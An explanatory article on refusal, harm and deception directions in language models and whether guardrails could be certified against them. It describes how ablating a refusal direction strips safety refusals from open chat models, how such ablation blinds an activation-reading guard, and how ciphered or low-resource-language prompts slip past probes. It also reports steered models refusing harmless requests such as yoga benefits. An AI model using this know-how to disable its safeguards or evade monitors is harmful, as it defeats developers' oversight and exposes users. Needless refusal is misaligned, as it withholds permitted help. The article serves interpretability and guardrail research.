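# Low-dimensional directions for refusal, harmfulness and deception in language models, and what a guardrail could certify with them

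## Directions in activation space, and why a compact description of harm would help a guardrail

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the models behind chat assistants to refuse certain requests, and many add a guardrail, a component that checks a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and blocks or corrects what it classifies as harmful. The usual test of a guardrail is to attack it and count the failures. An engineer who certifies a flight controller wants a proof that also covers situations no tester thought of.

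Experiments since 2024 have made a proof that a guardrail is correct look less remote for language models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing one direction from the internal activations of each of 13 open chat models could stop them from refusing. Other groups report simple linear tests that pick out harmful requests or lies. If a model has a compact internal description of harm, it might be possible to prove a guardrail correct against that description. But the proof would have to cover every activation that represents harm, and describing all of them may take many more numbers than the one that can be enough to detect it.

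### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that work on lists of numbers. Each token starts with a list called its embedding, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. An activation is the value of that total for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and 4,096 is common in models with seven or eight billion parameters.

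Layers communicate only through the residual stream. Each layer takes weighted sums of the stream's entries as input and adds its output back as weighted sums too. So if an early layer detects that a request concerns explosives and a late layer produces the refusal, the stream must carry that information between them. The information need not sit in any particular entry. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A single entry therefore means nothing on its own, and it is more useful to work with directions. A direction is a unit vector in the space, and every activation has a component along it, which is a single number.

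Researchers expect directions to carry meaning because of the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two versions of it. The weak version holds that networks encode some features approximately as directions. The strong version holds that they encode all or nearly all features this way and that the directions are at right angles, so changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. The directions can't all be at right angles if there are more features than dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the smallest case, in which three independent concepts share a two-dimensional space and moving along one must change another. Having more features than dimensions is probably normal, since Elhage and colleagues count 100 neurons (elementary computing units)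 in the preceding layers for each dimension of the residual stream halfway through a 50-layer transformer. The weak version would be enough for a guardrail, provided that harm is one of the features encoded approximately as a direction.

### A worked example in three dimensions

The difference-in-means method finds a direction by subtracting one average activation from another. In an invented example where each activation has only three numbers, the average over a set of harmful prompts is (3, 1, 0) and the average over harmless prompts is (1, 1, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, 0, 0), and scaling that to length one gives the direction (1, 0, 0). Arditi and colleagues use this method with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They compute a vector for every layer at several token positions, then keep the one that best switches refusals off and on in validation prompts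 while disturbing little else, so they choose it for its effect on behaviour and not for how well it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Consider a new prompt with activation (2.5, 0.4, 1.2). To find its component along the direction (1, 0, 0), we multiply matching entries and add the products, which gives 1 × 2.5 + 0 × 0.4 + 0 × 1.2 = 2.5. If we set the threshold at 2, halfway between the two averages, the prompt counts as harmful. A classifier like this, which compares a weighted sum of an activation's entries with a threshold, is called a linear probe. Other methods, such as logistic regression, find the weights differently but produce a probe of the same form.

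Directional ablation removes the component and leaves the rest. For a direction r and an activation x, the new activation is

x′ = x − (r · x) r

which turns (2.5, 0.4, 1.2) into (0, 0.4, 1.2), with a score of 0. The operation does not turn a harmful activation into a typical harmless one. It moves harmless activations as well: both averages land on (0, 1, 0), and the probe can no longer tell them apart. Arditi and colleagues apply it at every layer and every token position, since otherwise a later layer could simply add the component back.

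Steering instead adds a multiple of a direction to an activation. Adding (2, 0, 0) to the harmless average, (1, 1, 0), gives the harmful average, (3, 1, 0). If later layers respond to the first number, the model will treat a harmless request as it treats a harmful one.

Real directions do not line up with a coordinate axis, which makes the operations look more drastic than they are. Along the tilted direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the same activation, (2.5, 0.4, 1.2), has the component 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.82, and ablation gives (1.408, −1.056, 1.2). This changes two entries but removes only one dimension from the space of possible activations. In a real model, ablation shifts nearly all 4,096 entries a little, and 4,095 dimensions remain.

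### How experimenters score probes and interventions

The standard score for probes is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 3.1, 2.5 and 1.8, and three harmless ones score 1.9, 1.2 and 0.7. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 1.8 against 1.9, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. A guardrail needs a threshold, but the AUROC is calculated without one, so it does not show what fraction of harmful prompts the guardrail would miss. With a threshold of 2, this probe misses one of the three.

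Researchers usually measure interventions and attacks by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. To decide what counts as answering, Arditi and colleagues check for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and separately use a classifier to judge whether the output is harmful, because a reply without such phrases can still be incoherent or harmless. To compare their attack with others, they use the 159 standard requests from HarmBench, a public test set, along with its own classifier.

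### What a certificate adds to testing

Both scores are averages over a finite list of prompts. A certificate is a proof that a property holds for every point in a stated region, including untested ones. In the three-dimensional example, take the box of activations whose first number lies between 2.2 and 3.5, the second between 0 and 2, and the third between −2 and 2. The probe's score for any point is its first number, which is at least 2.2 throughout the box. Since the threshold is 2, this single comparison proves that the probe flags the entire box. Sampling a million points from the box and finding that the probe flags each one would be weaker evidence, because the box contains infinitely many points.

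The gap matters most when someone is looking for the exceptions. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) argues that red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system, can rule out only the attacks that were tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper grants that tests can support a numerical bound. For example, a car that drives a million miles without a test driver's intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles. But that bound holds only while the roads resemble the test roads, and attackers look for inputs that don't resemble the tests.

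Their paper is the fullest statement of provable safety as a research goal. They say a "guaranteed safe" system needs three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least gives a sound bound on the probability that it does. They rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9. They hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

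In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) arrived at a similar need through the design of AI systems rather than through verification. In his architecture, a system perceives the state of the world as an abstract representation, predicts how candidate actions would change that representation, and picks the actions with the lowest total cost. Some cost terms measure distance from the task's goal. Others are guardrail objectives, "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", which apply to every predicted state along the way. Somebody has to write each guardrail term as a function that takes a state representation and returns a high cost exactly when that state is dangerous.

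### Why "harmful" has no ready specification

That function is easy to write for an aircraft but not for text. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts outside the conversation (a dose that helps one patient may poison another), so a faithful specification would need a very detailed world model. The word "harmful" also has borderline cases. And a convenient proxy, such as a list of forbidden topics, may track harm well in ordinary use but stop tracking it once a capable system or a determined user optimises against the proxy.

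Kezins and colleagues add that text has no equivalent of the small neighbourhood used to verify image classifiers. For images, imperceptible pixel changes are a workable proxy for unchanged meaning, so a verifier can allow every pixel to change by that much and prove that the label stays the same. In text, a small change in wording can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, as with "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?", and two requests for the same poison may have no word in common.

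Dalrymple and colleagues mention a way around this problem, which is to require that the AI never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. They note that this needs a reliable method of extracting the system's beliefs, which is hard when the system is a black box. A harmfulness direction, if it exists and is reliable, would provide one. The "belief" would be a number, and "harmful" would be a region in a continuous space, where neighbourhoods and boundaries can be defined. Kezins and colleagues use this approach for guardrail classifiers, drawing shapes around the activations of known harmful prompts and checking the classifier over the whole shape.

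A certificate defined this way covers only the model's representation of harm. If the model represents a dangerous request as innocent, the proof will still be valid but won't prevent the harm.

### What each extra dimension costs

Control engineers have computed provable safe sets for decades, and their experience shows why the number of dimensions matters so much. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with two aircraft. The unsafe states are those in which the planes are within five miles of each other. Some other states are not yet unsafe but lead there whatever the pilot does. Together these states form the backward reachable tube, and everything outside it is the safe set. The method finds the boundary by computing a function that is positive in the safe set and zero or negative in the tube. The standard procedure lays a grid over the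 space of states and works backwards in time, computing a value at every grid point. It can handle sets of any shape, nonlinear motion and bounded disturbances.

The grid is the trouble. With 100 points per dimension, n dimensions need 100ⁿ cells:

| Dimensions | Cells at 100 points per dimension |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁶ |
| 6 | 10¹² |
| 4,096 | 10⁸¹⁹² |

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality* (2015) uses the six-dimensional figure to explain why dense grids fail in practical problems. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) estimates that storing one value per cell takes several terabytes at almost the same resolution. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five dimensions, and the grid algorithm in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still scales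 exponentially with dimension. A coarser grid doesn't help for an activation of 4,096 numbers, because even two points per dimension, the minimum for a grid, make about 10¹²³³ cells, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Engineers get past the limit when a problem has structure. They can split some systems into small parts and solve each separately, and for some linear systems they can replace the grid with a small matrix. DeepReach, which *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* builds on, trains a neural network to approximate the function, but the approximation then needs its own proof. A low-dimensional description of harm would provide such structure. If one number captured harm, the grid would have 100 cells. If it took three numbers, the grid would have a million cells, which a laptop can handle.

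However, a safe-set calculation must predict how the state moves, and predicting harm may take more dimensions than describing it at one moment. Even if one number records how harmful the conversation is at this token, its value at the next token may still depend on the other 4,095 dimensions. The calculation can treat those dimensions as a disturbance and let an imaginary adversary choose the worst values, as Bansal and colleagues do with the second aircraft. The guarantee still holds, but the safe set is empty if the adversary can move the harm number to any value in one step.

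Some proofs don't need a grid. Checking a linear probe over a box takes one small calculation per dimension, and 4,096 of them are quick to do. The difficulty is that a box around a few thousand scattered points in 4,096 dimensions consists almost entirely of space where no prompt ever lands, and the probe may fail there without failing on any real request. Fewer dimensions would help here too, by allowing a shape that fits the points more tightly.

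Some researchers have already applied reachability to language models, but they define the unsafe set differently. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, define failure by outcomes, such as a shopping agent letting its user's bank balance fall below the monthly cost of living. They use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to approximate the function that marks the safe set. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) defines failure inside the model, as the set of embeddings that belong to harmful responses, and obtains the boundary from a classifier trained on safety data. This classifier replaces the five-mile rule from the aircraft example, so any guarantee is subject to the classifier's errors.

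### Four meanings of "low-dimensional"

A claim that harm is low-dimensional in a model could answer any of four questions:

- Reading: how many directions does a probe need to tell harmful cases from harmless ones?
- Steering: how many directions must one push along to switch the behaviour on or off?
- Erasing: how many directions must one remove before no test can recover the property from what is left?
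- Enclosing: how many numbers does it take to draw a region that contains every harmful case and keeps the harmless ones out?

The answers can differ even in three dimensions. Suppose the harmless average is still (1, 1, 0), and there are two kinds of harmful request, weapons and fraud, with little scatter around their averages of (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). One direction is enough for reading. The sum of the first two numbers is 4 for both kinds of harmful request and 2 for harmless requests, so a threshold of 3 separates harmful from harmless perfectly.

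Erasing the property requires removing two dimensions. Removing only the direction of that sum moves weapons to (1, −1, 0), fraud to (−1, 1, 0) and harmless requests to (0, 0, 0). The old probe can no longer tell them apart, but a new probe on the first number finds the weapons requests and another on the second number finds the fraud. The three averages coincide only after both dimensions are removed. The number of dimensions that must be removed matters most directly for a grid, because a proof can ignore the remaining dimensions only if they contain no information about the property.

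Steering depends on what the later layers use, which the averages do not show. Suppose the layers that produce a refusal use only the first number. Adding (2, 0, 0) to a harmless activation then causes a refusal, while adding (0, 2, 0) raises the probe's score just as much but does not change the output. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, justifies steering on the grounds that probes often find features with no causal role in the model.

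In real models, a vector that detects a concept well can even suppress that concept when added to the activations. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) examined difference-in-means vectors from attention heads, the parallel components within a layer that move information between tokens, in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some vectors separated texts with a concept from texts without it very well but consistently suppressed the concept when added. The paper covered five concepts, such as myopia and corrigibility, but not refusal, so it does not show that a harm direction would behave this way. It does show that a good AUROC does not guarantee that pushing activations along the same direction will have the expected effect, or even the expected sign.

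Enclosing is the most demanding of the four because the region must contain every harmful request. Suppose the tester in the example had only weapons and fraud prompts, and that requests written in a cipher, which nobody tried, land at (0, 0, 0). Their sum is 0, further from the threshold than an ordinary harmless request, so the probe would miss them. The tester's AUROC, measured on weapons and fraud alone, would still be 1.0. Retraining the probe would not fix this, because the harmless average lies inside the triangle formed by the three harmful averages, and no weighted sum can put all three on one side of a threshold and the harmless average on the other. Adding a second cut-off on the same sum, to flag everything below 1 as well as everything above 3, would fix it, but a tester who had never seen a cipher request would have no reason to do so. A region in one piece would need two numbers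 and would have to bend around the harmless average.

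## Intervention experiments: removing or adding one refusal direction

A probe can show that activations on harmful and harmless requests differ along some direction, but the rest of the network may make no use of that difference. To find out, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Arditi and colleagues did this in two ways. They removed the component along a model's refusal direction r from every activation,

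x′ = x − (r · x) r

and checked whether the model still refused harmful requests. Separately, they added the difference-in-means vector to activations on harmless requests and checked whether the model began to refuse those. If the layers that produce refusals ignored r, neither change should have done much.

### Removal and addition in 13 chat models

The 13 models belong to five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Developers trained Qwen and Yi to refuse with ordinary fine-tuning, and the others with preference optimisation (training on comparisons between answers). Arditi and colleagues computed each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then tested it on different prompts. They tested removal on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, a public test set with ten categories such as malware, fraud and physical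 harm, and addition on 100 requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

Each reply in the removal test received two scores. The refusal score is 1 if the reply contains any of twelve stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, a classifier for harmful content, labels the reply safe. The two scores sometimes differ. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one model without its refusal direction explained that the Earth is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. Another model began with a stock refusal, then outlined the crime it had been asked to help with.

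Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests. In Llama-3 8B, 95% of replies contained a refusal phrase, and Llama Guard 2 rated 97% of all replies safe. Ablating the refusal direction cut these figures to 1% and 15%, so some replies without a refusal phrase were still rated safe.

In the addition test, adding the refusal direction to activations at only one layer was enough to make models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. It also refused to list present continuous verbs, replying that this would be "illegal and unethical". Because these replies describe the requests as harmful, the direction may represent something closer to danger than to refusal. But a model trained to give such reasons whenever it refuses would produce the same replies even if the direction represented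 only refusal.

The size of the effect varied between models. One measure is the log-odds that a reply opens the way the model's refusals usually do, where 0 means even odds. Adding the vector raised the average log-odds over 32 harmless validation prompts to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only to 0.13 in Llama-3 70B.

Ablation did little harm to most models' performance on three standard tests: MMLU for general knowledge, ARC for science questions and GSM8K for school mathematics. Scores stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of the originals in all models except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, and the largest drop was Qwen 7B's on GSM8K, from 48.1 to 41.8. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, every model lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes come close to what models refuse. The altered Llama-3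 8B could still repeat the sentence "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked, so ablation had not just blocked certain words.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) later used addition as a defence. In *Turning the Spell Around*, they permanently strengthened the refusal direction in nine chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. All nine then refused more of a set of 550 harmful instructions, and Yi 6B's refusal rate rose from 81.3% to 99.5%. Most of the models still answered harmless requests almost as often as before. The largest drop was in the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which went from answering 98.6% of harmless requests to 91.4%. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests in adversarial wording, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5 7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%.

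### Where one direction is not enough

Results differ greatly between model families, which the headline result does not show. Arditi and colleagues also measured attack success rates on the 159 HarmBench requests, with and without each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. All figures are percentages.

| Model | No intervention, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
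|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama-2 seems to respond more strongly than Qwen to system prompts in general, and the wording of their default prompts doesn't explain the gap. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's only tells the model to be a helpful assistant, but giving Qwen 7B the Llama-2 prompt lowered its rate only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Across 12 system prompts, Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

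I think these figures matter more than the paper's title suggests.

Ablation sets the component along r to zero at every layer and token, so r cannot carry the system prompt's influence in the ablated model. Yet with its default system prompt, Llama-2 7B still gave no harmful answer to more than three-quarters of the requests. Some of those replies may have been harmless or muddled rather than refusals, because HarmBench's classifier counts only harmful answers. But the most likely explanation is that instructions can also trigger refusal in Llama-2 through a mechanism that does not involve r. A specification of refusal in terms of r alone would omit that mechanism.

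The result may also be weaker in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that one direction separates refusal from general capabilities less cleanly in these models than in chat models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied four open models, including the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, and found that GPT-OSS-20B's own chain of thought could change its decision from complying to refusing, or the reverse. If the decision can change while the model is writing, a single reading at the end of the prompt may come too early. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to larger or proprietary models.

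### Other languages and other answer formats

A direction computed from English prompts might capture only how models refuse in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested this by translating harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages, which gave them 572 harmful test prompts per language. Because every language has the same prompts, differences in results between languages do not come from the topics, though they may partly come from translation errors.

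Before any intervention, Llama-3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Removing the English direction raised compliance substantially across the languages and models tested. When a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts was removed instead, compliance approached or exceeded 90% in every language in which the models normally refuse. With the English direction added, Gemma-2 9B complied with none of the harmful prompts in most languages.

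Yoruba is the exception. Gemma-2 9B already complied with 57% of the Yoruba prompts, and removing the English direction raised this to 87%. Adding the direction reduced compliance only to 28%. Wang and colleagues conclude only that the direction transfers between languages in which safety training has worked.

Their explanation for the transfer is that the directions computed separately in each language are nearly parallel, so removing one removes most of the others. But harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together outside English. In Llama-3.1 8B, the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for compact, well-separated clusters, was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. Harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the harmless cluster and the cluster of refused prompts. A guard could therefore use the same direction in all these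 languages, but a threshold set on English prompts might miss harmful prompts in the others.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) kept the language fixed and varied the form of the answer. They made open-ended versions of questions from WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They then measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the refusal direction r, which equals the activation's component along r divided by the activation's length.

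For questions that Llama-3.1 8B refused in most open-ended runs, the cosine was about 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended format and about 0.035 in the multiple-choice format. Harmless control prompts scored about 0.03 and a harmful reference set about 0.34. In Qwen3 8B the cosine was also higher in the open-ended format, but all the values were close to zero and only 67 refused questions were available, so Epifantsev and colleagues treat that result as suggestive. In Llama-3.1 8B, the same hazardous subject matter gives a different component along r depending on the kind of answer requested, so the component is not a fixed measure of how hazardous the subject is.

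### What "necessary and sufficient" establishes

Arditi and colleagues call their direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their experiments support the existence of at least one direction whose removal stops most refusals and whose addition causes them, but they don't show that it is the only direction with these effects. In the paper's limitations section, they describe the work as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to find the direction.

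The three-dimensional example shows why. The harmful average was (3, 1, 0) and the harmless average was (1, 1, 0). Suppose later layers use only the first number, and the model refuses when that number exceeds 2. The direction (1, 0, 0) then passes both tests, because removing it sets the first number to 0, and adding (2, 0, 0) to the harmless average raises that number to 3.

The direction (0.707, 0.707, 0), which is 45 degrees away, also passes both tests. Removing it from the harmful average gives (1, −1, 0), and the model answers because the first number is below 2. Adding (2, 2, 0) to the harmless average gives (3, 3, 0), and the model refuses. The direction passes even though half of its squared length comes from the second number, which the later layers never use.

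In a real model, many different directions can have the same effect on the output. A small change v to an activation changes the output by approximately Jv, where the matrix J gives the output's sensitivity to each entry of the activation. If Jw = 0 for another small vector w, then v and v + w have approximately the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, for this reason, infinitely many geometrically distinct directions have equivalent effects on behaviour for someone who can observe and change one layer. Experiments on refusal also find several directions, although *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different types of refusal share a substantial common component. A proof about one effective direction would not automatically cover the others.

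The interventions also do not show that r represents harm. Arditi and colleagues call it a "refusal direction" because of what it does, and say that it could represent harm, danger or nothing with a simple name. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that steering identifies a way to control the model. The claim that the model represents the concept needs evidence that the direction is a stable internal variable, for example that it keeps its role on new kinds of input. The language results are evidence of that sort. The answer-format result is evidence against harm as the concept, because the component fell by about two-thirds while the hazardous subject stayed the same.

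Evidence from base models, which have not been trained to refuse, is also mixed. For four chat models, Arditi and colleagues found that the base model's activations align with the chat model's refusal direction on harmful prompts and much less on harmless ones. They infer that safety training uses an existing representation. Reblitz-Richardson compared directions instead of activations in OLMo-3 7B, whose developer publishes its intermediate training stages. The base model's direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction, which suggests that later training built most of the chat model's direction. The two studies used different models and measurements, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Either way, a guard meant to detect harm needs a direction that tracks harm even when the model does not refuse, and probing studies have looked for one separately.

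### Why ablation defeats a guard that reads this direction

A simple guard could compute r · x for each prompt and block the prompt when the result exceeds a threshold. If someone has ablated r, the score becomes

r · x′ = r · x − (r · x)(r · r) = r · x − r · x = 0

because r has length one and so r · r = 1. This holds for every prompt, harmful or harmless. With a positive threshold the guard blocks nothing, and with a negative threshold it blocks everything. Every pair of prompts is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. No new threshold or additional training data can help a guard that sees only this number.

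A certificate would not help either. The earlier example proved that a probe flags every activation in a box where the first number lies between 2.2 and 3.5. The proof is still valid after the first number is ablated, but it doesn't cover any activation the altered model produces, because none of them lands in the box.

A one-number guard is attractive because refusal depends on a single direction, but that dependence also makes the guard fragile. If refusal depended on hundreds of directions, the guard would be harder to certify, but removing one direction would not disable it.

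Some defenders of open models try to make ablation less effective by training refusal to persist after one estimated direction is removed. *INSEP* (2026) instead proposes removing the separation between harmful and harmless activations, which attackers use to estimate the direction. If this prevents attackers from finding the direction, it probably also prevents activation guards that rely on the same separation from finding it.

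### Who can carry out the ablation

But ablation requires access to a model's weights or activations. Someone who uses a hosted model through a website can only send and receive text, so they cannot project out r, and a guard that reads r can still work. This protection is incomplete, since Arditi and colleagues found in one small model that input text alone can lower the component along r.

For an open model, *INSEP* describes an adversary with full access to the weights and effectively unlimited computing time offline. But an adversary who runs the model on their own machine can also delete the guard, whatever it reads, so the argument from ablation adds little here. It matters most when one party alters the model and another runs the guard. For example, a company might download a modified copy of an open model and attach a guard calibrated on the original. The guard would then read a component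 of exactly zero on every prompt and always give the same answer. The company could easily detect this particular failure, because an unaltered model would not produce those constant zeros.

A guard can also read a different direction, g. Ablating r changes the guard's score to

g · x′ = g · x − (r · x)(g · r)

If g is at right angles to r, the score stays the same. If the cosine between them is 0.1 and the activation's component along r is 10, the score drops by 1. The formula covers only the direct effect at one layer. Ablation at earlier layers may change what later layers compute, including the component along g, so only experiments can show whether useful information survives.

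There is some evidence that removing the one dimension that controls refusal can change a model's behavior without erasing much of what it knows about the content of a request. Arditi and colleagues asked Llama-3 8B which of five requests it should reject. After ablation it named the same three as before, including one for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail, though its reasons no longer made sense. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that ablation reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero, while a linear probe for moral content remained 100% accurate and the model's moral judgments hardly changed. This is encouraging for a guard that reads other directions, but the starting refusal rate was low, and a probe for moral content does not test whether a guard can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

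An adversary with access to the weights could remove g as well, and then any replacement for it. A guard that runs on a separate model avoids this problem as long as its operator controls that model. It processes the same prompt with its own weights, so changes to the chat model's activations do not affect its score. The operator has to pay for a second model, and any certificate then applies to the second model's representation of harm. If the chat model can understand a request that the guard's model cannot, such as one written in a cipher, the guard may let it through.

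## Experiments that count refusal directions

The difference-in-means method gives a single vector no matter how many directions affect refusal, so researchers need a search that can find more than one in order to count them.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by their effects. Adding more of a refusal direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should stop refusals of harmful requests while leaving replies to harmless ones unchanged. They turned both properties into a numerical penalty, started with a random direction, and adjusted it by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the penalty. The resulting direction can be far from the difference-in-means direction.

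Removing the refusal directions found by search had fewer side effects than removing the difference-in-means directions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 unaltered, 52.8 without its difference-in-means direction and 56.7 without the direction found by search. Across seven models, the drop in score was on average about 40% smaller with the directions found by search. Part of the difference-in-means direction therefore seems to carry something other than refusal.

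### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole families of refusal directions. A concept cone consists of all the directions

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where the basis directions b₁ to bₙ have length one and are at right angles to each other. With two basis directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. With three, it is an eighth of a three-dimensional space.

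The weights must be non-negative because a negative weight reverses a direction's effect, which can then cancel the effect of another direction. Suppose that adding either b₁ or b₂ raises the log-odds of refusal by 4. Adding −b₁ should then lower them by about 4. Adding b₂ − b₁ would therefore leave the log-odds roughly unchanged, so b₂ − b₁ would not be a refusal direction.

A cone includes only directions with non-negative weights, so it is much smaller than the space around it. In five dimensions, a random direction has five non-negative weights only one time in 32. Finding a five-dimensional cone that controls refusal therefore does not show that every direction in the five-dimensional space does.

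To test each cone, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from it and measured how often the model answered harmful requests after removing each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. But the weakest sampled directions became weaker as the number of dimensions grew, and in the Qwen 2.5 family this happened faster in smaller models. A plausible reason is that smaller models' activations have fewer dimensions, with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 14-billion one. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell markedly beyond four dimensions. There is no clear cutoff, so the count depends on how weak a direction can be and still qualify.

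The sampling also cannot establish that every direction in a cone controls refusal. Even if all 256 sampled directions had worked, the result would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.2% of the cone's directions fail. A certificate would have to cover those possible failures too.

### Orthogonal directions can still affect each other

If an activation equals b₁ + b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, removing b₁ leaves b₂ intact. The activation's projection onto b₁ falls from 1 to 0, while its projection onto the mixed direction 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ falls only from 1.4 to 0.8. A guard that uses the mixed direction would still flag the activation at a threshold of 0.5 but miss it at 1.

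Removing b₁ leaves the component along b₂ at 1, but later layers can still link the two directions. Suppose the next layer adds half of the component along b₁ to the component along b₂. The component along b₂ then rises to 1.5 in the unaltered model but stays at 1 if b₁ has been removed. A guard that measures b₂ after that layer therefore loses a third of its signal, even though the two directions are exactly at right angles.

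Wollschläger and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They searched for a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. They then removed each direction in turn and tracked the other through the layers on 128 harmful instructions. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer examined. Checking every layer catches indirect effects, including nonlinear ones.

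After adding a penalty for breaking this rule, they still found several directions independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once stopped more refusals, and removing four stopped more than removing the difference-in-means direction alone. Removing difference-in-means directions from several layers at once did not bring a similar improvement. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism.

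The experiment by Wollschläger and colleagues is weaker evidence about how many independent refusal directions there are. Each new independent direction had less effect than the ones before it. They suggest that the model may have only a limited number of such directions, or that the search may get harder as the constraints accumulate. If the search got harder, the true number could be much larger. They also optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding quite different mechanisms.

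### How many directions it takes to control refusal

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls a behaviour. Control should improve with each added dimension up to that number and then level off. They count a reply as a success only if it is coherent, because otherwise gibberish would count as suppressing refusal. They used three methods to build spaces of one, two, three and five dimensions, and tested them on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

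In both Llama and Qwen, one dimension was enough to control refusals of harmful requests. That direction had little effect on refusals in general contexts, such as when a model has instructions to refuse everything and the user asks how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Even five dimensions were not enough to control these instructed refusals. Removing up to five did little to stop them in Llama, and in Qwen it changed the refusals but also made replies incoherent.

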